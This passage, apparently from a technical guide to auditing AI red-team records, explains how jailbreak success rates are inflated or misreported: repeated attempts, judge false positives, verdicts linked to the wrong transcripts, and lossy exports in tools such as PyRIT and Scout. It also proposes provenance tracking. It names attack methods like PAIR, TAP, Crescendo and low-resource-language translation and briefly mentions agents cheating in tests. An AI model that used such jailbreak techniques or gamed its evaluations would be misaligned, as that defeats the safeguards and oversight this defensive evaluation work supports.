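The missing value also affected the attacker model, which normally receives each score as feedback. The examples in the instructions printed with Microsoft's sample tree attack pair a score of 0 with a refusal and 0.75 with partial compliance, and suggest different next steps for each. An attacker model that received 0 for R4 would probably respond as if the target had refused. Crescendo lost this feedback too, but rlundeen2 says that attack relies less on it.

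Failed runs from affected versions are therefore less informative than they look. An auditor can re-judge the saved responses to find the best conversation, but can't recover the branches the attack would have explored with correct scores. Success rates from these versions are probably too low, by an unknown amount.

The proposed fix saves the graded value in the score's metadata and requires tree attacks to use a threshold scorer, so that there is always a graded value to save. The sample run from March 2026 is consistent with this, since PyRIT used a threshold scorer even though the code doesn't name one, and the written rationale includes the graded score beside the verdict of true. However, the sample is weak evidence that the ranking works, because its branches scored only 1 or 10 out of 10, and a tool that used only true and false would probably have printed the same numbers.

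An auditor also needs to know the threshold. The sample run used 0.7, as does the example on Microsoft's reference page for the attack. The default in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.ObjectiveEvaluator*, part of an earlier interface, was 0.8. Since a score equal to the threshold counts as true, an R4 scoring 0.7 would succeed with a threshold of 0.7 but fail with 0.8.

The draft also proposed separate fields for an automated verdict, a human verdict and any auxiliary scores. The attack result class in Microsoft's source has only `last_score`. If a person overruled the automated verdict, an auditor would have to look elsewhere to find both verdicts.

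### How selection raises success rates

If K independent attempts each succeed with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, the same formula as in the caching example. For a target that complies with 1% of attempts, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a success rate of about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, the query limits of the PAIR and TAP settings described earlier. TAP could therefore look much stronger than PAIR even if its prompts were no better.

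Real attacks adapt after each failure, so their attempts aren't independent. Objectives also differ in difficulty, and applying the formula to an average success probability can give the wrong answer. Suppose attempts never succeed on half the objectives and succeed 20% of the time on the others. The average is 10%, so the formula predicts a 65% success rate after ten attempts. The actual rate would be 45%, because more attempts don't help with the first half.

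Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack. With one response per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100 responses per request, a search for stock refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A fine-tuned classifier found one for 80% of the requests, and a Qwen3 model following the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak evaluation, found one for 50%. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Some of the phrase search's successes were incoherent text with no refusal in it.

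The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. Against another small model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of objectives with up to 25 responses per objective. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a story, succeeded on 32% with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five responses per objective, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

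A tool that reports the best score has the same problem. Dreadnode lets users add trials to an earlier attack and then print the best score so far, which can never fall as the attack continues.

### How selection multiplies false positives

A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks a failed response as a success with probability f, and its errors are independent, then K failed responses produce at least one false success with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. If the target had resisted all five prompts in the running example and f were 5%, the run would still have had a 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, chance of being recorded as a success.

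*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) gives realistic values for f. Mu compared six judging methods with human labels on two sets of responses. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 responses that includes refusals, and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 responses without refusals. JADES may have had an advantage on JailbreakQR because the same work introduced both, but it also came first on JailMeter-Eva.

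JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5% on JailMeter-Eva, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Together with the other reported figures, this implies about 30 false positives among 257 failed attempts, or nearly 12%.

The number of verdicts quickly makes even a good judge unreliable:

| False positive rate | 5 failed responses | 90 failed responses |
|---|---|---|
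| 3.9% (JADES on JailMeter-Eva) | 18% | 97% |
| 5.8% (JADES on JailbreakQR) | 26% | over 99% |
| 11.7% (JailbreakBench on JailMeter-Eva) | 46% | over 99% |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for a real PAIR run. Many of the run's responses will be similar, so a judge that classifies one correctly will tend to classify the others correctly. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a false success would be no more likely with 90 responses than with one. Plain refusals are also easier to judge than the responses in JailMeter-Eva. Still, the false success rate of a long run will probably be well above the judge's error rate on a single response.

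PyRIT can print a judge's measured accuracy beside the attack results (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). This helps readers choose a judge, but the accuracy is measured on single exchanges, so a 5% false positive rate doesn't mean that 95% of runs in which the attack fails will be recorded as failures.

When real successes are rare, most reported successes can be false even if the judge wrongly flags only 5% of failed attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts and the judge catches 90% of those successes. For every 1,000 attempts, the judge flags 9 real successes and about 50 false ones. If each run stops at its first flagged response, only about 15% of the reported successes are real.

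Combining judges can help or hurt, depending on the rule. This table assumes three judges with independent errors, each with a false positive rate of 5% and a 90% chance of catching a real success:

| Rule | False success on one response | False success in five responses | Real success caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, or OR | 14.3% | 53.7% | 99.9% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 3.6% | 97.2% |
| AND | 0.01% | 0.06% | 72.9% |

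The majority rule is the best compromise here, but its benefit will be smaller in practice because judges often make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same underlying model.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the judge and the rule can together change an attack's measured success. They tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and took several responses per request. Across three models, it succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge. They checked 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which avoids refusal phrases but doesn't provide the help requested.

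The three methods used different rules for choosing among responses. The phrase search counted any success, the Qwen3 judge used its highest score, and a separate model chose one response for the classifier. The gaps in these figures therefore reflect both the judges and the reduction rules. The study is also small, with three older models, and nobody has validated its Qwen3 judge against human labels.

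### Correcting a success rate for judge errors

If people have checked a sample of verdicts, an auditor can use their labels to correct a success rate. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, present such a correction for a multi-turn attack. Two annotators labelled 279 conversation samples, and the judge's verdicts compared with theirs as follows:

| | People found no violation | People found a violation |
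|---|---|---|
| Judge found no violation | 142 | 18 |
| Judge found a violation | 15 | 104 |

The judge's false positive rate α is 15/157, or 9.6%, and its false negative rate β is 18/122, or 14.8%. Some of the observed successes are real ones that the judge caught, and the rest are failures that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

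true rate = (observed rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

Rahman and colleagues round α up to 12% and β to 15% to be cautious. With their observed success rate of 70.6%, the corrected rate is 0.586/0.73, or about 80%. The paper gives roughly 70%, which is an arithmetic error. The unrounded error rates give 81%. The corrected rate is higher than the observed one because, at these rates, the judge's missed violations outnumber its false alarms.

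But the 80% isn't a reliable estimate either. The table counts any violation, but an attack succeeds only if the judge finds a severe one. The table also covers one verdict per sample, while an attack gets up to three tries of eight turns each and needs only one severe verdict to succeed. The formula doesn't account for this selection, so it corrects the wrong rate.

The paper's estimate of false successes has a similar flaw. Rahman and colleagues put the chance of a false severe verdict at about 5% and conclude that around 95% of reported successes are genuine. This counts only one opportunity for error. If the 5% applied independently to every turn, the chance of at least one false severe verdict would be 21% over their average of 4.5 turns and 71% over 24 turns. The 71% is as high as the attack's observed success rate, so judge errors alone could in principle explain that rate.

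False verdicts alone are very unlikely to have produced the 71%, because the same attack with the same judge succeeded on only 45% of objectives against Llama-3.1-8B. The errors are probably correlated, less frequent than 5%, or both. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is strong. For a sound correction, people would need to label a sample of complete attacks, including failures, so that α and β describe the outcome after selection.

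### What exports and summaries leave out

Readers need the failures as well as the successes to correct a rate or change its denominator, but many reports omit the failures. According to Microsoft, PyRIT's printed report leaves out pruned conversations, the attacker model's chat and auxiliary scores unless the user asks for them. The open-source scanner garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, keeps each attempt's scores with the attempt, but its hit log lists only the successes.

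DefectDojo's import turns each PyRIT attack result into one finding and skips failed attacks, so it also drops the total number of attacks. Three successes in five attacks and three in five hundred would both appear as three findings. If R4 had scored 0.7, the running example would produce no finding.

According to DefectDojo's *PyRIT*, the import rates a successful attack as High, an undetermined outcome as Low and an infrastructure error as Info. The graded score appears in the description but doesn't affect the severity, because PyRIT users configure their own scales and the numbers aren't comparable between runs. This is sensible, but "High" therefore means only that the attack succeeded, not that the answer was very harmful.

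DefectDojo detects duplicate findings by comparing their titles and their identifiers from the original tool. The title combines the attack method and the objective, so ten runs of the same test will have the same title. Unless their identifiers differ, DefectDojo may treat ten successful runs as duplicates of one finding.

Strands Agents excludes errored attacks from the denominator of the success rate because a crash doesn't show whether the target would have resisted. In its second sample report, one of six attacks crashed and three of the other five succeeded, giving a rate of 60%. But the `passed` field is always true for an errored attack, so a script that counted this field would report that the target resisted three of six attacks, when it had resisted two of five.

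Excluding errored attacks can also raise the success rate. If the attacker model stops partway through, Strands counts the attack as a breach if one had already occurred, and as an error otherwise. In a run of 100 attacks, 80 might finish, with 16 breaches, while the attacker model stops early in the other 20, after breaches in four of them. Strands would then report 20 breaches in 84 attacks, or 24%, although the rate among the finished attacks was 20%. The report lists errored attacks separately, so an auditor can notice this.

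In PyRIT, an attack that crashes may not produce an attack result. PyRIT's executor can return the completed results and a separate list of objectives that didn't finish. An auditor who counts only attack results will miss those objectives.

In Strands, the `pruned_branches` field keeps the text of exchanges that Crescendo discarded, and the report's "blocked" column counts them. Other attack methods don't record discarded turns and always show 0, so a zero in this column doesn't mean that the target never refused.

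A summary can also be wrong even when every verdict it counts is right. Scout version 0.4.22, released on 20 March 2026, fixed a fault that let summary counts accumulate from one scan to the next (Meridian Labs, 2026). If one scan flagged ten transcripts and the next flagged five, the second summary could have shown fifteen. The same release made summaries count only positive values when one transcript has several results. Before that, the summary of a scan with one positive result and four negative ones could presumably have counted all five.

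Until version 0.4.28, Scout could also drop a result that had an explanation but no value when the scan served as an Inspect scorer. Scout now records "no answer" and keeps the explanation. For scans that predate these releases, an auditor should recount from the individual results and check how many transcripts have no result.

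## How misattribution misleads auditors and how to find it

A summary can be correct even when its verdicts are attached to the wrong transcripts. Suppose a fault in the running example swaps the scores of R4 and R5. T1b, which contains the harmful answer, then shows 0.4 for its second exchange, and T2 shows 0.9 for an answer that revealed little.

The run still has five verdicts and one success, its mean score is still 0.46, and its best score is still 0.9. Sums, means, maximums and success rates depend only on which verdicts exist, so rearranging them among the transcripts changes none of these figures. An auditor who recalculates the success rate from the stored scores will get the published number.

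Swapping verdicts between runs can change the success rate per run, but not the rate per verdict. If run A has two successes and run B has none, exchanging one of A's successes for one of B's failures raises the rate per run from 50% to 100%. A swap within a single run can change that run's outcome only if the scoring rule depends on position, as the last-score rule does.

Totals do expose some other faults. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first round of judging that gave a small model 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The program that read the verdicts searched for CORRECT first, which also matches INCORRECT, so it counted every INCORRECT verdict as correct. The researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts, so they knew the zero was impossible. Checking totals against the transcripts in this way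 is quick and worth doing, but it would miss verdicts swapped between conversations, because swapping leaves the totals unchanged.

### What an auditor would wrongly conclude

The 0.9 recorded for T2 is the judge's correct score for a different conversation, so an auditor who opens T2 finds a mild answer and may conclude that the judge made a mistake. The auditor might then raise the success threshold or make the grading instructions more lenient, and either change would make the judge miss real successes.

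Meanwhile, nobody has a reason to open T1b, because the harmful answer there now has a low score. Abandoned branches carry a similar risk. If a viewer shows the judge's criticism of a rolled-back answer beside the target's final conversation, an auditor will find nothing there to support the criticism and may dismiss it.

The developers may also fix the wrong prompt. Given T2 as the example, they might train the target to refuse P5, test P5 again, see a refusal and close the finding. But P5 had not produced a harmful answer before the training either, so the refusal doesn't show that they fixed anything, and P4 still produces one. To avoid this, they can first run the reported conversation several times against the unfixed target, since its answers vary. If the harmful answer never comes back, they should check that the verdict belongs to that transcript before they build a fix.

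### A finding withdrawn over who said what

Auditors and judges can also blame a speaker for words that came from someone else. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew a published finding because its judge may have done this. In the experiments, three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that the error was spreading through the team.

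A judge that flags any statement that contradicts the facts can't support that conclusion. If the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona, the judge flags the planner for mentioning Lisbon, even though the planner has caught the error.

Rodrigues tested this on saved outputs from a later, unpublished version of the study, in which the rate had risen from 0.289 to 0.554. Three judges labelled 1,832 outputs by whether each asserted a wrong value itself or attributed it to another source. Shared messages raised the rate by 0.20 when every mention of a wrong value was counted. When only values that agents asserted as their own were counted, the rate fell by 0.02, indistinguishable from no change. Of 50 outputs from agents that had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else and one gave the right destination.

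No person has checked these labels yet. The result also isn't uniform, since two of 40 such outputs with Llama agents did assert the wrong destination. Still, the original interpretation clearly went beyond the evidence.

The re-scoring that overturned the headline result took 5,757 judge calls and cost $2.71. It was possible only because the later study had saved the agents' outputs. The runs behind the published claim had saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them. In a red-team run, the same confusion could arise when a target repeats part of a harmful request while refusing it.

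Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, measured the effect of speaker errors on language-model judges that predicted how experts would rate simulated counselling sessions. In one set of recordings, a microphone failure had put both speakers on one channel, so software had to work out who was speaking. Correcting the speaker labels with the help of human annotation raised the judges' correlation with the experts' ratings by 0.08 to 0.10. Without that correction, the lower correlation would have looked like a weakness in the judges.

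### How a perfect judge comes to look 91% precise

A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags as harmful that really are harmful. Suppose the judge never makes a mistake and a share p of all responses is harmful. A fault then relinks a share m of the verdicts to responses picked at random. An auditor takes a "harmful" verdict and opens the response it points to:

- With probability 1 − m, the link is sound, and the response is harmful because the judge is perfect.
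- With probability m, the link leads to a random response, which is harmful with probability p.

The precision the auditor measures is therefore:

checked precision = (1 − m) + mp

If m and p are both 10%, this comes to 0.90 + 0.01, or 91%. Out of 1,000 responses, the auditor would on average find:

| | Shown as harmful | Shown as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful responses | 91 | 9 |
| 900 harmless responses | 9 | 891 |

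The total of 100 harmful responses in the records is correct, but the auditor would count nine false alarms and nine misses against the judge, which made no errors.

For an imperfect judge with a true precision of q, the checked precision becomes (1 − m)q + mp. A judge that is 90% precise would appear 82% precise under the same fault. An auditor who knows m can calculate the true precision as q = (checked precision − mp) / (1 − m).

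Random relinking is a convenient assumption, but real faults probably tend to mix up branches of the same run. If each run stops at its first success, it contains at most one harmful response. Any success verdict linked to the wrong response in that run is therefore linked to a harmless one, and the checked precision falls to 1 − m, or 90% in this example.

Even a mismatch in names can make a judge look much worse. In the Aegis test, where a judge must identify the agents at fault in a conversation, Xu and Gao measured GPT-4.1's precision at 56.0% with the speakers' names as released and 75.4% with the names normalized. Much of the apparent error seems to have come from the mismatched names rather than the judge's reading of the conversation.

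Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of misattributed verdicts for red-team tools. The 10% used here is only an illustration, and the real rate may be far lower or vary a lot between tools.

### Faults in the viewer

The viewer can mislead an auditor even when the stored link is correct. Meridian Labs reports that until version 0.4.28 of Scout, released on 29 April 2026, a fault in the viewer's timeline put error markers on every model and tool event. An auditor who believed the marker on R4 might have discarded a genuine harmful answer as the product of a failed call.

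The same release made citation links take branches into account and showed branches by default. Before that, an auditor could presumably follow a judge's citation to the wrong branch or overlook an abandoned one. Earlier releases in 2026 had fixed problems with displaying timelines beside results and viewing transcripts with several results. These faults didn't damage the stored records, so an auditor working from old screenshots can reopen the files in a current version.

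Reopening a file doesn't help if Scout misread the judge's answer before storing it. Until December 2025, Scout could misread answers containing decimals or negative numbers, and until February 2026, it could also misread an answer if the judge had written "Answer:" earlier, in its reasoning. An auditor can look for these errors by comparing the stored score with the judge's written explanation.

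Message numbers are another source of mistakes. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that Scout numbers the messages it shows to a judge (M1, M2 and so on) and links each of the judge's citations to the original message. Scout leaves out system messages by default, so in a conversation that opens with one, M1 is the second stored message. An auditor who counts by hand from the top of the transcript will be off by one and, where user and target alternate, will read the wrong speaker's message.

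A viewer can also show a label on text the judge never read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source package, built on Scout, that divides a long agent run into labelled phases. The phases form an unbroken band along the timeline, but some turns only receive the label of the surrounding phase. The underlying tables record which turns the judge read directly, so an auditor should check them before treating a label as a verdict on a particular turn.

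### What the log-analysis papers found

Three papers from 2026 deal with checking evaluation records, though none is mainly about misattribution. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) is a guide to the whole process, from choosing a question and reading transcripts to testing an automated scanner against human labels. The work came from several evaluation bodies, including UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* connects its contribution to earlier work on finding agents that cheat in tests.

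The worked example looks for refusals among agents attempting cybersecurity challenges. A keyword search was inadequate because the models worded their refusals in varied ways. A language-model scanner did much better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 on 400 samples. However, this result has a small misattribution problem of its own. The text names GPT-5 as the model being validated but then gives the result for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which judge earned the score.

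*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out four principles: decide what the analysis should test, confirm that the log contains what the test needs, validate labels against human ones, and measure how the labels relate to outcomes. It also recommends logging the grader's input, rubric and decision. For red-team records, this may be the most useful advice in the three papers, because knowing the grader's exact input would settle most disputes about what a verdict covers.

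Kirgis and colleagues' case study is τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents with 50 tasks. They found errors in 25 of them: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They measured how often 13 models passed a task on all five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the flawed tasks must have been only about 1.6%. The search had started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing them was bound to raise the average. But the researchers checked every task by hand and listed specific errors.

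Language models found most of these errors but also flagged tasks that had none. Measured against the manual review, GPT-5 found 92% of the flawed tasks with a precision of 0.66, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% with a precision of 0.73. Human reviewers also disagreed on some tasks, as a separate manual review by Amazon agreed with the first on 41 of the 50. A model can reasonably list the suspect verdicts, but a person should read the transcripts before deciding whether they are wrong.

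Pilditch and colleagues applied Transect to one very long run, in which an AI agent spent about 13 million tokens on a research project. A judge classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 82% of them. The researchers warn that this agreement shows the judge is consistent, not that its labels are correct. It is also no evidence that verdicts are matched to the right text, because a judge that reads the wrong text five times will probably give it the same label each time.

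### An audit in five steps

The order matters, because each step depends on the records that the previous ones have established:

1. List every conversation in the run, including pruned ones and attacker transcripts.
2. Check that every verdict resolves to exactly one text.
3. Confirm who wrote that text and which branch it is on.
4. Compare the evidence quoted in the judge's rationale with the linked transcript.
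5. Re-judge a random sample.

For the running example, the list should contain four target conversations, four attacker transcripts and five distinct responses. The auditor should draw it up before applying any filter. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs when they prepare their data, which makes sense for measuring refusals, but an attack that crashed may still have left a harmful answer. Transect analyses the earliest successful attempt by default, so an auditor who doesn't change this setting won't see the failures.

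In the second step, a verdict that points to two texts is easier to miss than one that points to none, and it often comes from an identifier that isn't unique. Pilditch and colleagues warn that several attempts can share a sample identifier, and that combining tables can repeat records. Transect raises an error if imported OpenClaw files contain duplicate transcript identifiers. Verdicts shared with copied messages also need care, since both copies should lead back to one original. A verdict on a whole conversation should point to a single text containing everything up to the last message the judge read.

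Swapped verdicts pass this second step because each still points to exactly one text. The third step catches some of them, such as a verdict on the target that points to a message from the attacker model. The auditor should also look for words that appear under the target's name but that the target did not write. Since version 0.4.25, Scout has put a tag around answers recorded as prefilled before showing them to a judge. To confirm the branch, the auditor reads the path the target saw, from the opening message to the judged one.

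### Tracing a quotation

Quotations are the best evidence for detecting a swap between branches. Dubois and colleagues recommend making judges cite the relevant part of the transcript, partly because judges sometimes report content that isn't there. Rodrigues required a short verbatim quotation for every wrong value a judge reported. Earlier versions of Petri also returned quotations with the scores.

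The auditor searches for the quoted words in the linked text and then in every other transcript from the run:

| Where the words occur | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only in the linked text | The link is sound |
| Only in another transcript | The verdict belongs to that transcript |
| In several branches | The words come from a shared opening or a stock phrase, so they settle nothing |
| Nowhere | The judge invented or altered the quotation, or the text changed after judging |

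In the swapped example, the rationale for the 0.9 would quote R4. The search would find those words in T1b but not in T2, showing that the 0.9 was matched to T2 by mistake and belongs to T1b.

An exact text search is safer here than asking a model whether the rationale suits the transcript. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested models on legal citations, including some that named the right court case but the wrong page. When models missed the wrong page, they accepted the citation because the topic matched, without confirming that the page supported the claim. Telling them to check the page caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Branches of one attack also share a topic, so a model could easily accept a rationale that belongs to a sibling branch.

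Such checks find mistakes even in careful work. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) required every quantitative claim in its grading criteria to match a verbatim quotation from a stated place in the source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One contradicted its source, and the other four were broader than the evidence supported.

### Re-judging without the old verdict

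The last step needs a reviewer who doesn't know the stored verdict. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) is a good model for this. A person reviewed 30 audits, ten for each of three judges, seeing only the target's view of the conversation and the grading rubric. The sample for each judge had four positive, three negative and three borderline verdicts. The reviewer could answer "can't tell", and did twice because the transcript didn't contain enough evidence.

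The reviewer agreed with only seven of one judge's ten verdicts. The study attributes this mostly to the reviewer misreading the rubric, not to errors by the judge. That may well be right, but it shows why a disagreement should be investigated before anyone decides what caused it.

A model that re-judges shouldn't see the stored record either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked judges whether cited documents were still in force. When the record supplied with the documents lacked some links to replacements, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than from the texts alone, usually without comment. Transect's optional verifier sees the first judge's answer, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a fresh verdict.

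Re-judging often misses broken links because most verdicts in a typical set are "harmless", and swapping two of those changes nothing visible. In the table of 1,000 responses, the fault broke 100 links but produced only 18 visible mismatches, or 1.8%. Noise in the judge can produce just as many. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave one judge identical input eight times for each of 774 runs, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. A 3% disagreement rate on re-judging is therefore almost no evidence about whether the links are correct.

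Sampling more of the "harmful" verdicts helps, since 9% of them are visibly wrong in the same example. The sample still needs some "harmless" verdicts, or the auditor can't find harmful answers that were scored as harmless. When a fresh verdict disagrees with the stored one, the auditor should repeat it a few times to rule out noise, then re-judge the other responses in the run. If one of them gets the stored score and fits the stored rationale, the verdict was almost certainly linked to the wrong response.

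### How many links to check

Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation sample as an open question, and chose 25% of their own data. For links, probability gives a usable answer. If a share r of the links is broken, the probability that n randomly chosen links are all sound is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1% and n at 300, this probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An auditor who checks 300 random links and finds no faults can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%.

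| Links checked, no faults found | Fault rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One fault among 300 links raises the limit to about 1.6%. It also gives the auditor a specific case to trace, which is probably more useful than the estimate.

The calculation assumes that faults occur independently, but one bug may affect every branch of a run and leave other runs untouched, so 300 links from three runs are much weaker evidence than one link from each of 300 runs. The result also applies only to the tool version and attack method that produced the sample.

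Each check has to test the link between verdict and transcript directly, using identifiers, quotations or the judge's recorded input. An auditor who only asked whether each verdict seemed to fit its transcript would have missed 82 of the 100 broken links in the earlier example and estimated the fault rate at 1.8% instead of 10%.

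## Provenance practices from experiment tracking

Most of the work in such an audit is recovering facts that the attack software had when it called the judge, such as which response it sent and with which instructions. Software can save these facts at the time using PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording how a piece of data came about. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the standard's data model.

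PROV has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a prompt, a response or a verdict.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A call to a model is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

Three relations do most of the work. An activity `used` an entity, an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity, and one entity `wasDerivedFrom` another.

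### The running example as a graph

Let V1 to V5 be the verdicts on R1 to R5, and J1 to J5 the judge calls that produced them. Suppose someone paused the run after the first layer to fix a fault in the judge's grading prompt, so the first two calls used the old prompt, G1, and the other three used the corrected one, G2.

| Judge call | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | R1 and G1 | V1 (0.3) |
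| J2 | R2 and G1 | V2 (0.5) |
| J3 | R3 and G2 | V3 (0.2) |
| J4 | R4 and G2 | V4 (0.9) |
| J5 | R5 and G2 | V5 (0.4) |

In PROV's text notation, the part of the graph around the successful answer looks like this:

```
wasDerivedFrom(T1b, T1-opening)
used(target-call-4, T1-opening)
used(target-call-4, P4)
wasGeneratedBy(R4, target-call-4)
used(J4, R4)
used(J4, G2)
wasGeneratedBy(V4, J4)
```

The first line uses `T1-opening`, which is T1 as it stood after one exchange, instead of T1 because T1 gained P3 and R3 after the copy, and T1b never contained them. Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities for a similar reason. PROV has a separate relation, `specializationOf`, to connect `T1-opening` to T1.

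The relations don't always show which text a verdict is about. If J4 had also read P4 as context, it would have used three entities, and the graph would not distinguish the judged text from the other two. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV allows a role on each `used` relation, so the software can label R4 as "judged" and P4 as "context". The label records which text the judge was meant to evaluate, but the judge may still evaluate the context, as happened with promptfoo's graders.

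### Following a fault through the graph

A program finds the verdicts that depend on the faulty prompt, G1, by collecting the output of every judge call that used it. It returns V1 and V2, and an auditor can re-judge R1 and R2 with G2.

But the fault also affected the second layer. The attacker model received V1 before it wrote P3 and P4, and V2 before it wrote P5. As with the graded scores that PyRIT lost, re-judging can't recover how the attack would have continued with correct scores. V4 is still a sound verdict on R4, because J4 used neither G1 nor V1. The auditor therefore needs two lists, one of the verdicts the faulty prompt produced and one of the later conversations that prompt influenced.

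If G2 were the faulty prompt, the first list would contain V3, V4 and V5. The attack result would also be in doubt, since the attack's success depends on V4.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of search for language-model agents. It extends PROV with a model invocation, an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where GPT-4o helps choose the control settings for each layer of a part. Every decision feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the print. One query traces a faulty decision back to the sensor data and then forward to the results it affected.

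The evaluation is preliminary. Souza and colleagues ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one, because the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not finished. This shows that the queries can be run, but it doesn't measure how often the records would be complete or correct.

In their model, a target call and a judge call would both be model invocations, so a red-team tool would have to add its own labels to tell them apart. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models don't specify how to represent prompts, responses or rejected alternatives, so the tool would also need its own definition of a pruned branch. Two tools could both produce valid PROV records but differ in whether they count T1, which lost without being pruned, as rejected.

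The links in such a graph aren't equally reliable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on provenance in language-model agents, sort them by origin. For a verdict, the three main origins would be:

- Instrumented: the software logs that J4 received R4.
- Inferred: an auditor or another model concludes afterwards that V4 must be about R4, perhaps from a quotation.
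- Declared: the judge's rationale cites R4.

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, since a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. They also leave time order out of their list of relations, because one event following another doesn't show that the second depended on the first. This is a reason not to match a score to a judge call merely because they appear next to each other in a log.

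Even an instrumented link shows only that the judge received R4, not that R4 justifies a score of 0.9. There is also little evidence about how well existing systems record the whole chain. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests this, but they may have missed some works because they selected them by following citations from 15 starting points.

### Runs and artifacts

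Machine-learning teams already record much of this provenance under other names. In ML Metadata, a library from Google's TensorFlow project, an artifact corresponds to a PROV entity and an execution to a PROV activity. Events mark each artifact as an input or output of an execution. A trained model's lineage is the chain that connects it to its data and code. MLflow, an open-source tracking tool, groups the parameters, metrics and output files of one piece of work into a run.

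Experiment-tracking systems were built mainly for training, where teams usually want to know which data and settings produced a model. If a team recorded the running example as a single MLflow run, the grading prompt could be a parameter, the success rate a metric and the transcripts one artifact. The team could then find every success rate that depended on G1. But V4 and R4 would be inside the transcript file, with no recorded lineage between them.

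The team could save every response and verdict as a separate artifact, but a long attack would produce hundreds of them. MLflow also offers tracing, which suits long attacks better because it records individual calls.

### What a configuration hash proves

A tracking system also has to identify the exact judge behind each verdict. A name such as "refusal scorer" isn't enough, because people edit prompts and settings. PyRIT calculates an identifier from a component's configuration. It writes out the component's class, its parameters and the components inside it, such as the model a judge calls, in a fixed order, then computes a SHA-256 hash of the result. According to Microsoft, the same configuration always gives the same hash.

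PyRIT also computes an evaluation hash, which leaves out details that shouldn't affect behaviour. For the model behind a judge, the hash includes only the underlying model's name, the temperature and `top_p` (another setting that controls randomness), not the web address or request limit. Two teams that run the same judge on different servers therefore get different component hashes but the same evaluation hash, so they can compare their results.

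| Change | Component hash | Evaluation hash |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model moves to another server address | Changes | Stays the same |
| Somebody raises the judge model's temperature | Changes | Changes |
| The provider updates the model without renaming it | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The judge scores R5 instead of R4 | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The last row matters most for matching verdicts to transcripts. The hash proves how the software configured the judge, but it doesn't show whether the 0.9 belongs to R4 or R5.

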